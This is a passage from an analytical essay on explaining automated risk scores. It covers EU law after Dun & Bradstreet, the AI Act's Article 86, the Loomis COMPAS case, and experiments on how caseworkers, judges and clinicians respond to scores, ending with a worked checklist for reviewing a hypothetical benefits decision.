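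The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the judgment depends on this finding. The same score could therefore count as a decision at one bank and only as information at another. If Ms A's office were in the EU, it could argue that her score did not decide what happened to her money, since its caseworkers find nothing wrong with 70% of the claims the model flags. The argument would be much weaker if a flag automatically held up her payments, as it did for new applicants in the Netherlands.

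German law also required the data used in a score to be demonstrably relevant to the probability being estimated, according to a recognised statistical method, and a score could not rest on addresses alone. This test was stricter than anything in Regulation B's comments, but it required only statistical relevance, which Ms A's changes of address would probably have. It also gave a rejected applicant no right to hear why the data were relevant, and the German court seriously doubted that the rule was compatible with the GDPR.

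### The 10-euro phone contract

A phone company refused CK, a woman in Austria, a €10-a-month mobile contract because a credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had judged her not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment. Her attempts to find out why led to the CJEU's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) on what the explanation of a score must contain.

CK first complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic behind its assessment. The agency went to court, claiming that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more. It had already given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her received "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score.

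Equal weighting would have explained very little, even if it were true. Suppose the agency had given CK 80 points for her age, 70 for her sex and 15 for her address, and averaged them to get 55. Only her address would have lowered the result, and she could not have known that from being told that the three factors had equal weight.

CK had won, but she still had no explanation. The City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the ruling, and it decided that the agency had already done enough, although the agency had told her nothing new. She challenged the city in Vienna's administrative court, which asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed:

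- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data received the same value, such as a range of ages
- a list of scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The list of scores was meant to let CK check the other information. With only her own figures, she could confirm that the formula produced her score, but the agency might have written a formula to fit. With other people's scores, she could check whether the agency had really used that formula. The court had good grounds for suspicion, because the information the agency had given CK suggested that her credit standing was very good, while the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

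In February 2025, the CJEU ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The judges reasoned that people can't contest a decision, or give their own view of it, unless they understand the reasons for it. The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful to how the agency used her data. If the real assessment differed from the one with equal weighting, the agency had to explain the difference.

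The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. It held that a company must make clear which of the person's data it used and how, even when the processing is complex. A complex formula is not an adequate explanation by itself, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The GDPR does not necessarily require the company to disclose its whole algorithm.

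The judges suggested that a national court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different data would have changed the result. This would have been an improvement for CK. If she had learned that the phone company would have accepted her at another address, she would have known what to object to. But the agency might have chosen to tell her about a less embarrassing factor. The court also noted that people have a separate right to see the data a company holds about them and check its accuracy.

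On trade secrets, the CJEU ruled that the agency had to give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which would weigh CK's interests against the agency's, rather than decide for itself what to withhold. An Austrian law normally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. CK might still never see the formula, but the regulator or court would see it and could notice if the agency's explanation was false.

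CK might be dissatisfied even with an explanation that fully complied with this ruling. If her address had lowered her score, the agency would have to tell her so, but it would not have to show that her address was a fair reason to refuse her a phone contract, or tell her how many people with her score fail to pay.

### New rights for borrowers and others

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to start applying on 20 November 2026, goes further for people who want to borrow. Article 18(8) gives a borrower the right to a clear explanation when an assessment of her creditworthiness involves automated processing of her data. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing, its significance and its effects on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask for a review. Górski points out that she doesn't have to show that the lender drew strongly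 on a score, only that the processing was involved.

The directive also limits what lenders may consider. Under Article 18(3), they must use relevant and accurate information about the borrower's income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and only what is necessary and proportionate for the loan. Researchers have tried scoring borrowers by their friends on social media, but a lender would find it hard to defend such a score under this rule. A duty to name factors would not give borrowers the same protection, because a lender could truthfully name an irrelevant factor. CK's phone contract would probably not qualify as credit, though, so the directive would not have helped her.

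Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers a wider range of decisions. The Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including many in public benefits, employment, education and policing. A person can ask for an explanation if an organisation used a high-risk system's output to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she considers that the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. This right applies even if a human made the final decision. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

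Of these rules, Article 86 comes closest to requiring the full letter that the office could send Ms A. It requires the office to explain the system's role, which was to select her claim, and the main elements of the decision, which were the bakery's report and her declaration. An office that explained only how the model worked would leave out half of what the article requires.

Anyone in her position may have to wait a long time to use this right. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which are the ones Article 86 covers.

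The status of Article 86 itself is less clear. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not list it among the postponed provisions, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so the right probably has no practical effect before then.

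Public authorities and their suppliers have even longer, until 2 August 2030, to bring a system already in use into line with the Act, unless its design changes significantly before then. A private employer that keeps using an old system without significant design changes may never have to comply.

### Does "explanation" mean justification?

Górski argues that the right to an explanation should include a legal justification, and his main example is credit scoring. He says developers created most technical explanation methods to find faults in their own models. Researchers showed lawyers passages of text in which software had highlighted the words that mattered most to a classification. The lawyers, who were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, were unsure what to make of them. Górski reasons that if lawyers struggle with such an explanation, a rejected borrower can hardly use one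 to defend herself. He calls a law that requires no more than such an explanation a "regulatory fiction".

Górski also relies on the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires lenders to explain the significance and effects of the processing as well as its logic. This wording suggests that an account of the model alone is not enough. He compares a bank that uses an outside credit score to a judge who hears an expert witness. A Polish judge doesn't have to follow the expert's opinion, and if she does, she can't justify her ruling merely by saying that an expert has decided. Górski wants the bank to set out the facts of the case and the relevant law and contract terms, and to show how its conclusion follows from them.

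A bank might explain that an applicant takes home €2,100 a month, pays €1,500 in rent and existing debts, and has asked for a loan with repayments of €450. That would leave her €150 to live on, and the bank's lending policy requires at least €600. She could dispute each figure, or ask why the bank requires €600. A list of attributions that ranked income first would give her much less to dispute.

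Some courts have asked for far less. Górski cites rulings in Amsterdam and Austria that companies need to disclose only how much each factor counts across all cases. These rulings are hard to reconcile with Dun & Bradstreet, in which the CJEU said that people have a right to an explanation of the result as well as the mechanism. The judges' concern that people should understand the reasons for a decision also supports Górski's view.

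But the CJEU defined the right as one to learn how a company actually used someone's data. If a bank could satisfy that right with a sound legal argument instead, it might refuse an applicant because of her address and then justify the refusal by her income. She needs to know the real factors to detect this, and she needs the justification to judge whether the refusal was right. Górski argues persuasively that technical details are not enough, but a justification should supplement a faithful account of the system's role rather than replace it. Article 86 has the advantage of requiring both separately.

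### A secret score in a Wisconsin court

Wisconsin allows judges to see a risk score even when its calculation is secret from everyone in the courtroom. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a 2013 drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview. It rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales.

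The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor nevertheless cited them as factors in sentencing. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision, and his risk scores. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld Loomis's sentence. Loomis had argued that he could not challenge his COMPAS risk score because the tool's maker, Northpointe, would not disclose how it weighed the factors. His expert witness testified that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The court noted that the COMPAS report listed 21 questions with the answers recorded for him, including that police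 had arrested him 12 times. He could check those answers and argue that other evidence showed the score to be wrong, but he could not dispute how the model weighed them.

The justices did impose limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to send someone to prison or how severe the sentence should be. It also can't be the determining factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community, and the judge must explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Any report that contains a COMPAS score must also come with written warnings:

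- Northpointe keeps the weights secret.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody has yet tested it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring.
- It was designed for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

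The requirement of independent support is sensible. It resembles asking whether the office could correct Ms A's payment without a model, and it could, using the wage record. But the justices accepted that Loomis's sentence met the requirement partly because the trial judge said, at a later hearing, that it would have been exactly the same without the score. A judge can easily say this afterwards, and nobody can check it. There was no reason to bring up a secret score if it made no difference, and if it did make a difference, Loomis had no way to examine how it affected his sentence.

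The warnings also don't help a judge decide how much the score should count. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) argues that a person can't give a prediction appropriate weight without knowing the reasons for it, so human supervision doesn't make up for the secrecy. For example, the trial judge said the score reinforced what he had concluded from Loomis's record. But according to Northpointe's guide, COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history. The judge may therefore have counted the same 12 arrests twice, once directly and once through the score, and he could not know how far the two overlapped without knowing how the score weighted its inputs.

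Two justices agreed with the outcome but wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may consider a score but not rely on it. That line is hard to draw, since considering a score usually means letting it have some influence. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted trial judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. She also disclosed that the justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court refused it.

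The CJEU was interpreting data protection law, while the Wisconsin court was deciding what the Constitution requires at sentencing, so the rulings don't contradict each other. But it is uncomfortable that a woman who wants a €10 phone contract can have a regulator or a court examine the secret formula, when Loomis faced years in prison and neither he nor his judges saw how COMPAS had calculated his scores.

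### Facts, relevance and confidence

None of these rules requires all three things that an adequate explanation for Ms A needed: facts about her, an account of why they mattered and a statement of how sure the office was.

| Rule | Facts about the person | Why they matter | How sure the decision-maker is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | The main factors the lender actually used | Not required | Not required |
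| GDPR, after Dun & Bradstreet | Which of her data the company used | How the data led to the result, but not whether they should have | Not required |
| Consumer Credit Directive | An explanation of the assessment | Lenders may use only relevant financial information | Perhaps, as one of the "risks" |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The main elements of the decision | Probably, if it was one of the main elements | Not mentioned |
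| Loomis | The answers behind the score, and other factors that support the sentence | The judge must explain how the other factors support it | General warnings, without error rates |

All five rules require at least some facts, although a fact as minor as "length of residence" can count. The AI Act's ban on predicting crime from profiles alone is stricter, because police can use its exemption only if they already have verifiable facts linked to a crime. The rules differ more on relevance. Regulation B doesn't require lenders to explain why a factor counted, whereas the Consumer Credit Directive restricts which factors they can use.

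Stating a score's uncertainty is the least common requirement. Only Loomis clearly requires written warnings about a score's limits, and those warnings are the same for every defendant. They don't include the share of people with the defendant's scores who went on to reoffend, or the number of cases behind that figure. The "risks" in the Consumer Credit Directive could include the chance that an assessment is wrong, but they could also mean risks to the borrower's privacy. The GDPR's preamble calls for sound statistical methods that minimize errors, but this concerns how a company calculates a score, not what it tells the person about the score's accuracy.

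This gap probably exists partly because legislators wanted to expose discrimination and mistakes in people's files, and naming the factors helps with both. The default rate for a band of scores reveals much less about a model than its weights do, though lenders might still object that it is commercially sensitive. An applicant who learned that 90% of people with her score repay their loans would also have a good reason to ask for a closer look at her finances.

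The office's full letter included a sentence telling Ms A how often its wage matches were right, which may have prompted her to ask whether the wages were hers. The office could have left that sentence out without clearly breaking any of these rules.

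## What do people do when they are given scores and explanations?

Laws that give people explanations assume that people will use them well, so that a caseworker gives a flag no more weight than it deserves and Ms A objects if the wages are not hers. Researchers have studied how officials use scores in real cases but have mostly tested explanations on people making hypothetical decisions, so we know less about how people use explanations than about how they use scores.

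### Forty-one meetings in Colorado

In Douglas County, Colorado, a team of caseworkers discusses each report of suspected child abuse or neglect and decides whether to investigate. The county introduced a tool that scores each child from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years, and then randomly chose which teams could see the score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings about 207 reports, some of which came with a score.

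Teams discussed a report before looking at its score. If the score matched their view, they noted this and went on to the next report. The researchers never saw anyone question a score that agreed with the team. The teams found scores in the middle of the scale useless. One caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me. I don't know what that means."

The screen also displayed the percentage of children at each score whom the tool expected the authorities to remove, but the caseworkers discussed only the scores. The predicted risk was under 5% for scores below 9 and only 35% even at 20, so a 12 was neutral only in that it was near the middle of the scale. The percentage needs to be in the first sentence staff read, since they may ignore it in a chart beside a large number.

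When a score surprised caseworkers, they usually kept their decision and looked for a fault in the tool. They argued that it gave too much weight to a family's history or to alcohol, or that it lacked context. Some of these objections were sound. The tool did not use the new report, so a team that had just read about an injury had good reason to discount a low score. But caseworkers also talked as if the tool used parents' criminal records, which it did not. One explained a low score by saying that the family's history contained only a drink-driving charge. A short list of what the model did and did not use, like the one in Ms A's confidence statement, would have corrected that mistake.

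The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker drew her colleagues' attention back to cuts that could have come from scratching, though nobody had ruled out abuse. This seems a good way to use a score, because the team went back to the evidence and found their reason there.

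The study also found no statistical association between scores and decisions, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that a ten-point rise in the score nearly doubles the odds of an investigation or cuts them by more than half. The transcripts are better evidence, although they come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them.

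### Trials in which scores did change decisions

A larger trial suggests that officials can respond usefully to scores. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomly varied whether child protection supervisors in Northampton County saw a risk score beside the usual records, across 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities grew.

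This is encouraging, and it fits the Douglas County finding that staff mainly respond to extreme scores. Reports may have fallen partly because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom people were reporting. As with Ms A, a good average doesn't replace evidence about the particular family.

A score can be useful even if staff could have found the information behind it themselves. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment with 4,681 reported families in which the score came from child welfare records that workers could already open. Most children had already been reported, without an investigation, before investigators first confirmed them as victims, so there was plenty of room to choose better which reports to investigate. The effects across whole counties have been small. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, compared 121 counties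 in eight states and found that adopting such tools reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by about 1%.

### What an override rate measures

Organisations often defend a scoring system by pointing out that staff are free to reject its recommendations. The obvious check is the *override rate*, the share of recommendations that staff reject. A trial with judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows why this rate is hard to interpret.

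*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which judges decided, soon after an arrest, whether to release the person on a signature alone or require cash bail, which means depositing money with the court. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment used age and criminal history to score the risk that the person would miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turned the scores into a recommendation. The researchers calculated a recommendation in every case but gave it to the judge in only a random selection. We worked out the following rates from the paper's interim counts for 1,891 cases.

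| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision differed from the recommendation | 284 (30.1%) | 232 (24.5%) |
| Signature release when the tool recommended cash bail | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended signature release | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |

Judges who saw the recommendation departed from it in 24.5% of cases, while judges who had not seen it would have departed from it in 30.1%. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, and most of the agreement would have happened anyway. If the court had published only the 24.5%, readers could not have known how much the tool influenced judges. A very low override rate would be just as ambiguous, because staff might be deferring to the model or reaching the same conclusions on their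 own.

An override rate also doesn't show whether the overrides were right. To find out, the researchers had to deal with a gap in the data. When a judge requires bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done after an unconditional release, so nobody knows how often requiring bail was a mistake. Let *q* be the unknown share of people who would behave well if released on a signature. Among all cases, let *a* be the share whom the judge released in this way and who behaved well, and *b* the share whom the judge released and who did not. The judge's error rate is then:

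(*q* − *a*) + *b*

The first part counts people who had to post bail unnecessarily, and the second counts releases that went badly. The researchers chose at random which cases came with a recommendation, so *q* should be the same in both groups and cancels out when they subtract one error rate from the other. That leaves only shares they can observe, so they could learn whether the recommendation improved decisions without knowing either error rate.

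In the study, the judges' error rate was essentially the same with and without the tool's recommendation. Always following the tool would have predicted missed hearings and violent crimes less well than the judges did, mostly because it would have required bail from more people who didn't need it. The judges rejected its advice to require bail nearly half the time, and they were often right to do so.

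An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect on decisions. But it found signs that the tool made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky. These effects could partly cancel each other out, so the tool may have changed decisions for some people even though the average effect was small.

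A trial that shows judges scores in half the cases could give a misleading picture of how they would respond if they saw scores in every case. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge's response as depending on how often she sees scores, how much capacity she has to act on them, and how many wrong predictions she has seen. The model is theoretical, but it gives an office good reason to keep measuring after a trial ends. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on risk tools in criminal justice and find that the studies differ so much in their assumptions and concepts that it is difficult to say what researchers have established.

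### When the score itself is wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County's child maltreatment model let researchers see how staff respond to wrong scores in real cases. The software miscalculated some inputs, so call screeners sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported that screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to reject a recommendation to investigate the highest-scoring families.

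The screeners didn't know about the fault, and no explanation of the score had alerted them to it, but they could compare the score with what the caller had told them and with the family's records. Many of the errors were mild, so the study shows that people can partly compensate for a faulty tool, but it doesn't show that they will catch every serious mistake. It also suggests that staff need their own access to the evidence and enough time to read it.

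In a 2023 experiment, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients in written cases with chest X-rays. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary AI model raised this by about three percentage points. Predictions from a deliberately biased model, which for instance tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by about 11 points.

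Some clinicians also saw an explanation, a picture highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. These pictures didn't seem to expose the biased model, which is what people hope explanations will do. They raised accuracy with that model by about two points, which could be due to chance, and left it nine points below what the clinicians managed alone. A short note from an imaginary colleague, giving a diagnosis and the reasons for it, raised accuracy by about eight points. The colleague was always right, so the comparison with the biased model isn't fair, but clinicians evidently can use reasons about the patient.

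Later studies haven't shown that explanations solve this problem. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone, and providing an explanation made no significant difference. Adding the AI tended to help when people were better at the task, but when the AI was better, adding people tended to lower its accuracy. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and models have improved so much since then that the AI is probably now the better of the two more often.

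This result gives only limited support for letting the model decide about Ms A, because it comes mostly from tasks in which people and the AI judged the same material. Her caseworker has a wage record that the model never used, just as the Allegheny screeners had the caller's account. A human check is more likely to be worthwhile if it adds new evidence than if it only gives a second opinion on the same inputs.

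Fluent written explanations can also fail to protect people from mistakes. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave diagnostic advice written by a language model to 44 doctors trained in using AI. The researchers planted errors in some of the advice given to half the doctors, who scored about 14 percentage points lower than the rest. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that may give doctors even less reason to check each answer.

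Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported more encouraging results in 2023 from five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. An explanation could reduce people's reliance on its wrong answers, but only if it made checking an answer much easier than solving the maze. A highlighted route is easy to check because anyone can see where it runs into a wall, but a clinician shown a bright patch on an X-ray still has to work out whether the patch shows pneumonia.

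This helps to explain why some of the office's possible explanations are more useful than others. The caseworker can't check a statement that late forms contributed 0.12 to Ms A's score, but if she reads that the office logged a form on 12 February, she can look at the envelope. Solving mazes is very different from assessing benefit claims, and nobody in these experiments was deciding about a real family's income. But it still seems sensible for an office to require that an explanation be easier to check than the original question is to answer.

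Explanations may also make decisions fairer, as *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports in an evaluation of parole decisions. That would be worthwhile, but decisions can be fairer overall even if one prisoner's file contains somebody else's convictions.

### Who has to write reasons

An office can discourage staff from using their judgement without forbidding it. Britain's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends people for immigration decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, based on documents the campaign group obtained through freedom of information requests, reports that officials must give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

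Suppose an official receives 60 recommendations a day and would reject 15 of them if she read them all carefully. If she has to write a reason for each rejection, and each reason takes five minutes, rejecting all 15 would take 75 minutes, while accepting them would take no extra time. She could therefore accept some recommendations she doubts, even if she doesn't trust the tool.

The Home Office has told the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations. That removes one possible pressure on officials, but accepting and rejecting still take different amounts of effort. The Home Office also described IPIC as a set of business rules that suggest which action an official could consider next. If so, the recommendations aren't necessarily risk scores, and accepting one may sometimes mean only opening a case. But the training materials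 refer to recommendations about bail conditions and deportations, where a careless acceptance could do serious harm.

The report of a one-sided rule seems right, though officials may still choose to give reasons when they accept a recommendation. In a statement published by Privacy International, representatives of people affected by IPIC said that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons, which suggests that at other times they do record some. But optional reasons do little to protect a person in immigration detention, because a reviewer who finds only an acceptance on the file can't tell whether the official spent an hour reading the case or just clicked a button.

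Asking officials why they rejected a tool's recommendation can help developers fix the tool and help managers spot officials who ignore good advice. But officials can also be wrong to accept a recommendation, and those mistakes are harder to find if nobody has commented on them. An office could require one sentence in both cases, naming the document or event that the official relied on. If that takes too much time, it could require reasons only when the action would harm someone, whatever the tool recommends.

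The order of the steps also matters. Douglas County's teams formed a first view before looking at the score, which probably helped them keep their own judgement but may also have made them too quick to dismiss the tool. Ms A's office could ask the caseworker to read the flag, check the documents and write down what she found before she sees how high the score was. She would then have her own finding to compare with the score.

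### When an explanation puts people off appealing

People also respond to explanations of decisions made about them, and a court or benefits office may welcome their response for the wrong reason. In November 2026, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* described a study in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group got an explanation of how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

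On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation. The researchers attribute most of the increase in trust to a feeling that the court had treated people with respect.

Feeling respected has some value, since a court that explains its rulings treats people better than one that doesn't. But these rulings were imaginary, and the reported averages don't distinguish people who should have appealed from people who shouldn't. An explanation that persuades someone to accept a wrong ruling does harm, even if she feels respected. The explanation of how the AI worked is the more worrying of the two, because the same general description could accompany either a correct or a mistaken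 ruling.

Other experiments also suggest that trust is a poor measure of an explanation's quality. Pfeuffer and colleagues asked 929 people about hypothetical decisions about allocating resources, varying both the result and how transparent the system was. Whether the result was favourable predicted trust and perceived fairness better than any other single factor. In older experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people saw AI judges as less unfair relative to human judges when the AI's rulings were easier to interpret. All of these studies measure perceived fairness, but someone who has received a wrong decision may be badly placed to judge whether it was fair.

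An invented example shows what an office should measure instead. Suppose it corrects 200 payments because of wage records. In 190 cases the claimant earned the wages, and in the other 10 somebody else earned them. The office tries three letters. The first gives no explanation, the second describes how the system works, and the third names the employer, month and amount.

| Letter | Appeals from the 190 who earned the wages | Appeals from the 10 who did not | All appeals |
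|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| How the system works | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Employer, month and amount | 38 | 9 | 47 |

Both explanations reduce the number of appeals, but only the third letter reduces the number of mistakes that go unchallenged. The general description in the second letter reduces appeals from everyone by the same proportion, and six mistakes go unchallenged, one more than if the office had explained nothing. The third letter reassures people who recognise the wages and alerts those who don't, so only one mistake goes unchallenged. A manager who looked only at the total number of appeals would think both explanations were improvements.

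These figures assume that people respond sensibly to specific facts. Researchers still need to test this on people whose own money or liberty is at stake. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of UK evidence, found no study of what happened to individuals after an AI-assisted process had sorted, advised on or decided their case. The evaluations it found drew mostly on the views of staff who used the systems. To find out whether its letters work, an office would have to recheck a random sample of decisions, including ones that nobody appealed, and count how many of the people who received wrong decisions had challenged them.

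## How should a reviewer test the explanation of a risk prediction?

Ms A tells the office that she has never worked at Harlow Bakery and asks it to look at her case again. A reviewer who had no part in the decision takes out the letter of 14 May, her claim form, the employer's report and the caseworker's notes. The letter is clear and specific, but it could still be wrong. He can test it with seven questions, asked in this order so that he knows a fact is true before he spends time weighing it.

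| Question | What to do if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Are the stated facts true in the primary evidence? | Drop the false ones and decide again without them |
| Did these facts drive the decision? | Find out the real reasons, and don't uphold the decision on new ones |
| Do they bear on the outcome predicted? | Drop the irrelevant ones, even if they are true |
| Has the office counted each fact only once? | Remove the repetition and work out the probability again |
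| Is the stated confidence right for people like her? | Use a rate from comparable cases, or admit that nobody knows |
| Did anyone look for contrary evidence? | Look for it before confirming the decision |
| Does the action fit what remains? | Choose a milder action, or none |

### Truth, influence and relevance

To check the facts, the reviewer reads the bakery's report itself and compares the name, insurance number and month with the claim form. If his screen displays only "undeclared earnings: yes", he is looking at a computer's conclusion and has to find the record it was based on. One false fact doesn't always defeat a decision, since the other facts may be enough to support it.

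To find out whether the wages led to the decision, the reviewer can check when the caseworker opened the record and what she wrote before 14 May. He can also look at claims the model didn't flag but which had the same conflict between wages and form. If the office left those claims alone, the wages can't be the whole reason it corrected Ms A's payment.

To test relevance, the reviewer asks which rule connects the fact to the outcome. The rules connect this benefit to earnings but not to moving house, so the claimant's changes of address can justify a check but not a correction.

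### Adding up the evidence

The reviewer can use odds to see how much each piece of evidence contributes. Odds compare the chance that a claim is wrong with the chance that it is correct. The office flagged 120 wrong claims and 280 correct ones, so the odds for Ms A start at 3 to 7, which is the same as 30%. For each new piece of evidence, he multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, meaning how many times likelier that evidence is if the claim is wrong than if it is correct:

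new odds = old odds × P(evidence if wrong) / P(evidence if correct)

Suppose that 40% of wrong flagged claims come with a record of wages missing from the form, and that 2% of correct ones do, mostly because the wages belong to someone else. Such a record is then 20 times as common among wrong claims, so finding one raises the odds that a flagged claim is wrong from 3:7 to 60:7, a probability of about 90%. In ten batches like hers, 480 wrong claims and 56 correct ones would have such a record, so about 90% of the 536 claims with one would be wrong.

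The bakery then confirms that someone else with the same name earned the £640. A mix-up like this is about as likely when a claim is correct as when it is wrong, so its likelihood ratio is roughly 1.

| Evidence | Odds that the claim is wrong | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 to 98 | 2% |
| Score | 3 to 7 | 30% |
| Score and wage record | 60 to 7 | 90% |
| Score, after the bakery's reply | 3 to 7 | 30% |

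Only the score is left. The caseworker may still have acted reasonably given what she knew on 14 May, which matters if the office is deciding whether to retrain her. Whether Ms A gets her money back depends on what the office knows now. An office can't defend an old decision with reasons it found later, but that rule doesn't stop a claimant from using later evidence to show the decision was wrong.

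The calculation also undermines the office's statement, in its letter to Ms A, that it had not used her score to recalculate her payment. The flag multiplied the odds by 21, from 2:98 to 3:7, and the wage record multiplied them by a further 20, which brought the probability to 90%. If the record were equally strong evidence for claims the model hadn't flagged, the record alone would give odds of 40:98, or 29%, which is too low to justify recalculating her payment.

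The office could have fixed this by calling the bakery before it took any money. If the bakery had confirmed her address and produced a signed contract, that evidence might have been 1,000 times more likely if the claim was wrong than if it was correct. The odds that the claim was wrong would then have been 2,000 to 98, a probability of 95%, without using the model.

### Why an input can't count again

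If the reviewer notices Ms A's late forms, the right multiplier for her odds of 3 to 7 depends on how common late forms are in the wrong and correct claims among the 400 the model picked. The odds come from counting what happened to those claims, and the model had already used late forms to pick them. If 90% of the wrong flagged claims and 90% of the correct ones had late forms, lateness can't help him tell them apart, and the multiplier is 1. Late forms are four times as common in wrong claims as in correct ones across all 10,000 claims, but multiplying by 4 would then wrongly raise the odds to 12 to 7, or 63%.

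An input can still add some information beyond the flag. For example, the office found that 45% of claims were wrong among flagged claimants who had moved twice. The office has to measure this among flagged claims. It can't use a multiplier calculated from all claimants, because the model flagged people partly for the same fact.

Repeated evidence is harder to notice when it appears in several places. The tax authority, a credit agency and the benefits office may all have the £640 on file, but if they all copied the bakery's report, their records are only one piece of evidence and repeat the same mistake. A colleague who finds Ms A's file suspicious after seeing her score may only be repeating the score. In the Loomis case, the judge may have counted the same 12 arrests twice, once directly and once through COMPAS.

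If Ms A's forms were on time after all, the reviewer has to run the model again with the right dates, which lowers her estimate from 0.30 to 0.10. He can't remove the effect of the false input by simple division, because the model's inputs interact.

### Confidence, contrary evidence and action

The letter told Ms A that 190 of the last 200 matched wage records belonged to the right person. This is true but too reassuring, because the office counted all its matches, and most matched records agree with the claim form. The office acts on records that conflict with the form, and a stranger's wages nearly always do. Records matched to the wrong person are therefore much more common among those the office acts on than among matched records in general. The office should have counted only the records that conflicted with a form.

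To find out whether anyone looked for contrary evidence, the reviewer asks what he would expect to see if Ms A's claim were correct, and whether the caseworker checked for it. She could have called the bakery or asked Ms A for bank statements. Her notes should also list searches that found nothing, because these are evidence too. Suppose a full search of employers' reports finds genuine undeclared wages in 40% of flagged claims that are wrong, but finds none for Ms A. The odds that her claim is wrong then fall from 3:7 to 1.8:7, or from 30% to about 20%.

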